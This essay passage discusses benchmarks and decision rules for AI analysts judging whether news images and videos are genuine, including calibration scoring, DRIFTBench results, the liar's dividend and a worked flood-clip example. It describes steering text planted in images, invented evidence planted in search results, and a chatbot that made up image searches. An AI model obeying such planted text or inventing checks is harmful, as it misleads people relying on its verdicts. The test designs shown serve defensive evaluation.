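Most tests compare an answer with a single label that fact-checkers settled on after days of work. An analyst in the first hour of a flood has much less evidence, and may be right to assign a 70% probability to a claim that later proves false. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a continuously updated test of written news. The test gives models sets of evidence from different times to imitate the confusion of a developing story.

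The organisers can wait until the truth is known and check whether, across many items, about 70% of the claims that a system rated as 70% likely were true. They don't have to decide the correct level of belief for each item at each time. A system should also become more accurate as evidence arrives.

Some questions never get a clear answer, such as whether a heavily retouched photograph still counts as authentic. If seven of ten experts say it doesn't, the usual practice is to label it "not authentic". A system that gives a 70% probability to that label then gets a squared error of 0.09, and one that gives 100% gets a perfect 0. If the test instead scores each answer against all ten opinions and averages the errors, the 70% answer gets 0.21 and the 100% answer gets 0.30, so the test no longer rewards certainty about a question that divides experts. This method suits disputes over definitions,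 but if evidence later settles a factual question, the test should use that evidence instead of the vote.

### DRIFTBench and redrawn pictures

A system that understands a news item should give the same verdict when only the presentation changes. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Drifting Away from Truth* (2026), tested this with DRIFTBench, a set of 16,000 news items. They began with 2,000 genuine pairs of photographs and captions and 2,000 false pairs, in which the photograph and the caption came from different reports. They then used generative models to make six kinds of variant:

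- genuine items with a redrawn picture, a reworded caption, or both
- false items with a redrawn picture, an invented story, or an invented story and a picture to match

Three graduate students checked a sample of the redrawn and reworded items and judged that at least 96% had kept their meaning. Rewording captions had little effect on the six systems tested, but redrawing the pictures lowered the systems' F1 scores by an average of 14.8 points. The table covers redrawn pictures with their original captions. The last two columns and the share of genuine items called false are calculated from the published results.

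| System | False items called false: original, redrawn | Genuine items called false: original, redrawn | Ratio for "false": original | Ratio for "false": redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91%, 93% | 24%, 64% | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88%, 91% | 11%, 47% | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 56%, 65% | 9%, 37% | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| CMIE | 88%, 72% | 6%, 27% | 14 | 2.7 |
| SNIFFER | 76%, 71% | 7%, 24% | 11 | 3.0 |
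| LEMMA | 67%, 55% | 7%, 17% | 9.2 | 3.2 |

All six systems labelled far more genuine items as false. The three top-ranked systems, which were general-purpose models, also caught slightly more of the false items, so they had mainly become more likely to label any item false. The specialised systems ranked below them got worse at recognising both genuine and false items.

Part of this drop comes from the way DRIFTBench labels its items. A redrawn picture of a genuine event keeps the label "real", although a generator made it. A system that called the picture fake for that reason would be marked wrong despite being right about its origin. At least one error had a different cause. GPT-4o-mini connected an original photograph with Prince Harry's military service in Afghanistan, in line with its search results. It then treated a redrawn version, with a soldier in an Apache helicopter, as unrelated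 to the caption. An editor might well agree that the redrawn picture is not evidence about Prince Harry. The test would be fairer with separate questions about the picture's origin and the caption's truth.

Li and colleagues also planted invented evidence among the search results for the redrawn items. The drop in accuracy ranged from 3 points for SNIFFER to 27 points for LEMMA. LEMMA fell to 42% and Qwen-VL-Plus to 37%, both worse than guessing. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected a horse picture falsely paired with a caption about the racehorse Bobs Worth, then accepted the pairing when a planted page title repeated the caption. All six systems are now old, but the method would work equally well on newer ones.

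### Text that tries to steer the model

A forger can also put misleading words in the image itself, such as a false "verified" stamp or an instruction to any AI that reads it. A multimodal model reads these words along with the rest of the user's request, so it may obey them when it should treat them as part of the evidence.

To measure this, organisers could make three copies of each item: one plain, one with neutral text, and one with text written to steer the model towards a verdict. The neutral copy is needed because any overlay can disturb a model, as the made-up news badge did in RA-Bench. If the verdict changes only with the third copy, the model is probably following the words. Half of the steering texts should present a fake as real and half should present a genuine item as fake, since someone could benefit from either error. A good analyst would report the text and leave its estimate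 of the event almost unchanged.

### Full Fact's planned benchmark

Full Fact is developing a benchmark for language models. It argues that no independent public-interest body systematically checks whether AI services are accurate, transparent, timely, consistent or responsible. Users can rarely check for themselves. In a YouGov poll that Full Fact commissioned in March, only 3% of UK adults found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated, while 20% trusted AI tools to provide accurate information (Full Fact, 2026).

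The charity's trial asked about new claims shortly before publishing the answers, which most tests don't do. A benchmark could add true claims and genuine pictures, and count correct answers as well as errors. Repeating each question would measure consistency. Transparency is harder to score, but one starting point is the charity's June report, which calls for rules that make AI systems state their sources, uncertainty and limitations clearly.

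The companies' complaints about the trial are also useful for designing tests. Full Fact used programming interfaces partly because it couldn't tell which model versions people were getting in the apps. A benchmark could test both the app and the interface on the same day, both upload the file and paste the link, and record any version information the company provides.

### A test of origin, context and claim

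The following design would measure how well calibrated an AI analyst's beliefs are on each of the three questions. It would cost more than VERITAS because people rather than models would establish the truth.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Sound items | 1,500 genuine images, recordings and videos with a correct caption and a true claim |
| Other items | 300 of each of five kinds: genuine media with a correct caption and a false claim; miscaptioned media with a true claim; miscaptioned media with a false claim; synthetic media with a true claim; synthetic media with a false claim |
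| Subjects | Each of these 1,500 items shares an event, or at least a type of event and scene, with a sound item |
| Timing | All events happen after the systems' training data ends; organisers save search results one hour, one day and one week after each item appears |
| Files | The earliest available file, a copy that has passed through two social platforms, and a screenshot |
| Tools | The file alone, then the file with each set of saved search results; a separate live test covers the public apps |
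| Answers | Three probabilities: that a generative model made or altered the media, that it shows the stated place, time and event, and that the claim is true; then a decision to accept, reject or withhold |
| Truth | Three investigators settle each question a month later from original files, witnesses and official records, and record any disagreement |
| Runs | Five for each item, with varied wording |
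| Scores | Brier score and calibration for each question and each kind of item; both error rates; cost under at least two sets of costs; results recalculated for streams with 1%, 10% and 50% false items |
| Abstention | 200 items appear with and without the decisive evidence |
| Steering | 200 items appear plain, with neutral text and with steering text |

The test includes many genuine items because a small sample can't confirm a low rate of false rejections. The organisers would keep the items secret until every system had answered, then publish them and collect new ones for the next round.

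The systems would also estimate the probability of each claim without seeing the media. Suppose the river did reach the town hall, and the systems are shown a generated picture of the flooded square. From the river gauge and local reports alone, one system gives the claim a probability of 80%. After seeing the picture, it gives a 95% probability that the picture is synthetic, 5% that it shows the stated scene, and 30% that the water reached the hall. Its squared errors are 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.49. Their average is 0.165, which is better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But the separate scores, along with the fall from 80% to 30%, show that the system recognised the fake and wrongly treated it as strong evidence that the water had not reached the hall.

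## Thresholds for accepting, rejecting or withholding judgment

A probability alone isn't enough to decide what to do with a clip. If a flood video has a 30% chance of being false, an editor could reasonably run it, drop it or wait, depending on how much harm each mistake would do.

### Three costs and two thresholds

Let p be the probability that an item is false, meaning fabricated or miscaptioned. Let A be the cost of accepting a false item, R the cost of rejecting a genuine one, and H the cost of holding the item for more checks. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

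- accept: p × A
- reject: (1 − p) × R
- hold: H

The analyst should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Let p be the probability that the item is synthetic, A the loss from accepting a synthetic item, R the loss from rejecting an authentic one, and H the loss from withholding judgment. Accepting is better than withholding judgment when p is below H/A, and rejecting is better than withholding judgment when p is above 1 − H/R. If A = 10, R = 5 and H = 2, the analyst should accept below 20%, reject above 60% and withhold judgment in between. At 40%, for example, the expected loss is 4 for accepting, 3 for rejecting and 2 for withholding judgment.

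An analyst who has to answer yes or no would switch from accepting to rejecting at R/(A + R), which is 33% here. Holding is worthwhile only if H is less than AR/(A + R), or about 3.3. H has to include the delay and any mistakes still likely after the extra checks. If no available check could change the decision, holding only delays it.

The costs below are invented, but they show how far the thresholds can move.

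| Setting | A | R | H | Accept | Hold | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 10 | 5 | 2 | Below 20% | 20–60% | Above 60% |
| News alert | 20 | 5 | 2 | Below 10% | 10–60% | Above 60% |
| Slow investigation | 20 | 20 | 1 | Below 5% | 5–95% | Above 95% |
| Intelligence warning | 5 | 50 | 4 | Below 80% | 80–92% | Above 92% |

A news agency can't recall an alert from people's phones, so A is high. A later correction may not undo the harm. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) found that fake videos influenced even people who believed a warning that the videos were fake. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fake scandal videos on 2,085 people and found that the videos damaged reputations but fact-checks reduced the damage.

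A war-crimes investigator can wait months, so the range of probabilities for withholding judgment is wide. In the intelligence case, a clip seems to show preparations for an attack on a building. An unnecessary evacuation is a nuisance, but ignoring a real threat could be fatal, and waiting may use up the time left. Evacuating is right even if the clip is 75% likely to be false, although the warning should give that figure.

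A chatbot in a browser usually has no values for A, R or H, so it should give the probability and leave the decision to someone who knows them.

### The liar's dividend as a cost of false rejection

Wrongly rejecting a genuine recording wastes evidence and can help the person it incriminates. That person gains the liar's dividend, the benefit of calling genuine evidence fake, and can cite the analyst's verdict as support. R should therefore be higher for recordings that accuse somebody. In the first example, raising R from 5 to 20 moves the rejection threshold from 60% to 90% and leaves the acceptance threshold at 20%, so a clip that is 70% likely to be false would be put on hold instead of being rejected.

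The term "liar's dividend" comes from Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*. They argued that learning how convincing fakes can be makes people more willing to doubt real recordings, which makes false denials more credible. The dividend would therefore grow as public education about deepfakes succeeded. They expected liars to benefit from existing distrust of the news and from people's tendency to accept whatever suits their beliefs. They also feared that news organisations would hesitate to report real events in case the footage turned out to be fake.

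*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) discusses how a commander at the International Criminal Court, faced with a recording of an unlawful order, might say that somebody cloned his voice. The paper points out that such a challenge can have procedural value even if the judges eventually reject it.

An analyst should give a bare denial little weight, because people also deny genuine recordings that damage them. If everyone shown in a fake would call it fake, and 90% of people shown in a damaging genuine recording would do the same, a denial has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favor of fakery. It would raise a 20% probability that the recording is fake to about 22%.

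### Experiments on false denials

For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each person learned about a real insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians from a written report or, in two of the experiments, a video. In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or falsely called the story misinformation. One version of the false claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

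When used against written reports, the two versions raised average support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with silence. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Voters from the opposing party also became somewhat more favourable.

A politician's false denials of video evidence produced no significant gain in three of four tests. The fourth, from an experiment just after the 2022 US elections, found a gain of 0.14 standard deviations when the politician blamed opponents. Part of the gap between text and video could come from wording, since the politician denied the written story but had to claim that somebody had faked the video.

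The liar's dividend may also be little more than the usual benefit of a denial. Politicians who claimed misinformation did 0.10 standard deviations better than those who apologised, but not significantly better than those who simply denied the story. False claims of misinformation didn't lower general trust in the media compared with silence. In one experiment, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim removed the gain, but the gain had been only 0.08.

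These experiments ended before video generators were widely available. If viewers resisted the claims because they thought video was hard to fake, that resistance has probably weakened. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested such claims in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Each participant watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, then read either a false claim that the clip was a deepfake or an apology. On a scale from 1 to 7, the false claim raised ratings of one politician's leadership from 2.97 to 4.39 and the other's from 3.01 to 4.07. It also made people more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

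That is a large effect, but the experiment compared the deepfake claim with an apology, which confirms the offence. Only about a sixth of the gain was statistically linked to people's doubts about the video. Much of the rest may reflect the damage done by admitting fault, so the experiment doesn't show that a deepfake claim works better than silence.

A politician's reputation can limit the liar's dividend, the benefit someone gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed a recording as AI-generated, and investigations later found it authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that his false claim deceived relatively fewer people than an actual deepfake did. Many people who responded to the claim judged it by his reputation or called for accountability.

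### Whether warnings damage trust in genuine media

Chesney and Citron's worry about public education has some support. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two experiments in which warnings made people more likely to call videos fake, including real ones, without helping them spot the fakes. In signal detection terms, the warnings changed people's response bias but not their sensitivity.

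More specific training can do better. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Without a lesson, people recognised 61.3% of fake images. Written tips on common flaws raised this to 68.8%, and the same tips with example pictures raised it to 74.3%, while trust in real images did not fall. A game, practice with feedback and an explanation of how generators work made no significant difference. Two weeks later, no group did significantly better than people who had received no lesson.

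*Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* found that tips on spotting AI images helped people tell true headlines from false ones but also lowered belief in the true ones. Merely seeing AI videos may have a similar effect. In a 100-person experiment reported in *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026), people who had watched clearly labelled AI videos were more doubtful about the genuine videos that followed.

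An AI analyst that adds "AI fakes are now very common" to every answer could make its users worse at judging genuine footage. A finding about one item, such as a watermark or an older copy, gives them a reason to doubt only that item.

### How to report a judgment

A useful report gives separate answers on origin, context and claim, because readers easily mistake one for another. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes a UK survey experiment in which labelling a policy article as AI-made lowered its perceived accuracy, even though the label described only the article's origin.

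Each answer needs a number or a phrase with a defined meaning. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent argued in *Words of Estimative Probability* that analysts should decide how likely an attack is and then find words that convey exactly that judgment. Ordinary language often fails to do this. A survey reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions. Official scales also differ, with "very likely" meaning at least 90% in the UN climate panel's reports but sometimes 80% in US intelligence.

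The US intelligence standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) defines seven steps:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

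The directive separates likelihood from confidence, which describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning. It bans stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. An analyst who thinks a clip has a roughly even chance of being genuine might have high confidence in that figure after thorough checks, or low confidence because nobody has checked anything. Analysts also need to state the basis for their confidence. The National Intelligence University lists the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it.

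A writer in The Cipher Brief, a US security publication, calls the scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and recalls debates over whether something was likely or very likely. Giving a numerical probability alongside the term avoids most of those debates. It also lets analysts express probabilities below 1% or above 99%, which the scale doesn't cover.

The report should then list each check that somebody actually ran, the file used and the raw result. If a detector gave a score of 0.85, the report should include that score and how often genuine clips get such a score. A log or link for each check lets readers catch invented ones, such as the image searches that Copilot made up. Under ICD 203, analysts should also state the assumptions behind their conclusion, consider alternatives, and say what evidence would change their judgment.

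A decision to withhold judgment should also come with a probability. ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. "We can't tell" is much less useful to an editor than "about 40% likely to be false, and the original file would probably settle it".

### How readers take a chatbot's answer

People may not check a chatbot's answer unless the design prompts them to. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an online experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. The assistant then gave them false information, including, in some cases, the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the assistant more credible when it was more conversational, even when the information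 was blatantly wrong.

Some people also saw a small warning icon, a button they could click to check the answer, or a button they had to click before continuing. The icon alone didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it. They may have been more sceptical already, which could exaggerate that button's benefit.

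The experiment was about health advice, so its results may not carry over exactly to images and video, but it suggests that a disclaimer at the bottom saying "AI can make mistakes" offers little protection. An AI analyst would probably do better to write plainly and put a link beside each finding to the evidence for it, such as the older copy or the detector's output.

### One clip from prior odds to publication

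In this example, which uses invented figures, an anonymous account posts a clip of water on the town hall steps. As in the earlier example, the analyst starts with a 20% chance that the river reached the hall, based on the river level, and a 60% chance that genuine footage would surface if it did. Of the 100 false flood rumours in the newsroom's log, six came with an old clip and four with a synthetic one, so the chance that a false rumour comes with a convincing clip is 10%.

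The chance that genuine footage exists is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. The chance of a false clip and no genuine footage is 0.1 × 0.88, or 0.088. Now that a clip has appeared, the chance that it is false is 0.088/(0.12 + 0.088), or 42%. With A = 10, R = 5 and H = 2, the editor should hold the clip.

The analyst then runs four checks. The middle columns give the chance of each result under each explanation, and the last two give the analyst's updated beliefs.

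| Check and result | If new and genuine | If old | If synthetic | Clip is false | Water reached the hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any checks | – | – | – | 42% | 62% |
| No watermark found | 100% | 100% | 60% | 38% | 65% |
| Detector flags the clip | 5% | 5% | 20% | 53% | 51% |
| Image search finds no earlier copy | 100% | 74% | 100% | 51% | 54% |
| Clip shows scaffolding that went up that morning | 90% | 1% | 5% | 4% | 96% |

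The scaffolding changes the result most, dividing the odds that the clip is false by about 24, while the detector's flag less than doubles them. The clip also has no signed record, but so few phone videos have one that the analyst can ignore its absence. If the newsroom had stopped after the image search and demanded a yes or no, it would have rejected the clip, because the 51% probability that it was false is above the 33% cut-off.

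If the chance that the clip is false is 4%, the editor should publish under the rule, but that result relies on a guess that a synthetic clip would have a 5% chance of showing the scaffolding. If a forger could easily have started from a photograph taken that afternoon, the 5% might be 50%. The chance that the clip is false would then be 28%, and the editor should hold it. The decision changes when the chance that a synthetic clip would show the scaffolding passes about 31%. The analyst therefore searches local accounts for pictures of the scaffolding from the same side of the square and finds none. A private photograph could still exist, but 5% now looks more reasonable than 50%, and the editor decides to publish.

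The newsroom's record would read:

- Origin: almost certainly a camera recording (96%). Two watermark detectors found nothing. A forensic detector flagged the clip, as it does 5% of genuine clips.
- Context: almost certainly the town hall on Tuesday night (96%). The builder confirmed when the scaffolding went up.
- Claim: almost certain that water reached the hall (96%). This relies mainly on the clip and the river level.
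- What would change this: an earlier copy, a photograph that a forger could have used, or a council engineer's report that the steps stayed dry.

The published sentence could read, "A video posted on Tuesday night almost certainly shows floodwater on the town hall steps, though the council has not confirmed it."

The three probabilities are close because the clip is the main evidence for all of them. If the uploader admitted to generating the clip, the chance that it was a camera recording would fall to almost zero, while the chance that water reached the hall would fall to about 9%.

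### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Most of these inputs are estimates, and multiplying them can make a hunch look like a measurement. An editor who decides without numbers still makes assumptions about how common fakes are and how much harm a mistake would do, but nobody else can see or challenge them. If the figures are written down, others can vary them one at a time to see which ones affect the decision.

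In the town hall case, most of them matter little on their own. Doubling the chance of a false clip, halving the chance that the river reached the hall, or halving the chance that anyone filmed it would each raise the chance that the clip is false from 4% to only about 8%. All three changes together raise it to 27%, which would mean holding the clip. Leaving out the detector lowers the original 4% to about 1%. A fair report would therefore give the 4% with the range from 1% to 28%, and explain that the top of the range depends on whether a forger had a photograph of the scaffolding.

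The estimates of harm can also be rough. If there is a 4% chance that the clip is false, publishing is the right choice as long as running a false clip would be less than about 24 times as bad as waiting.

Varying the inputs can't reveal an explanation that the analyst never listed. A burst water main could also have put water on the steps that night. The clip would then be a genuine recording of the right place and time, but the claim that the river had reached the hall would be false. None of the four checks would have caught this, but a call to the water company might have.
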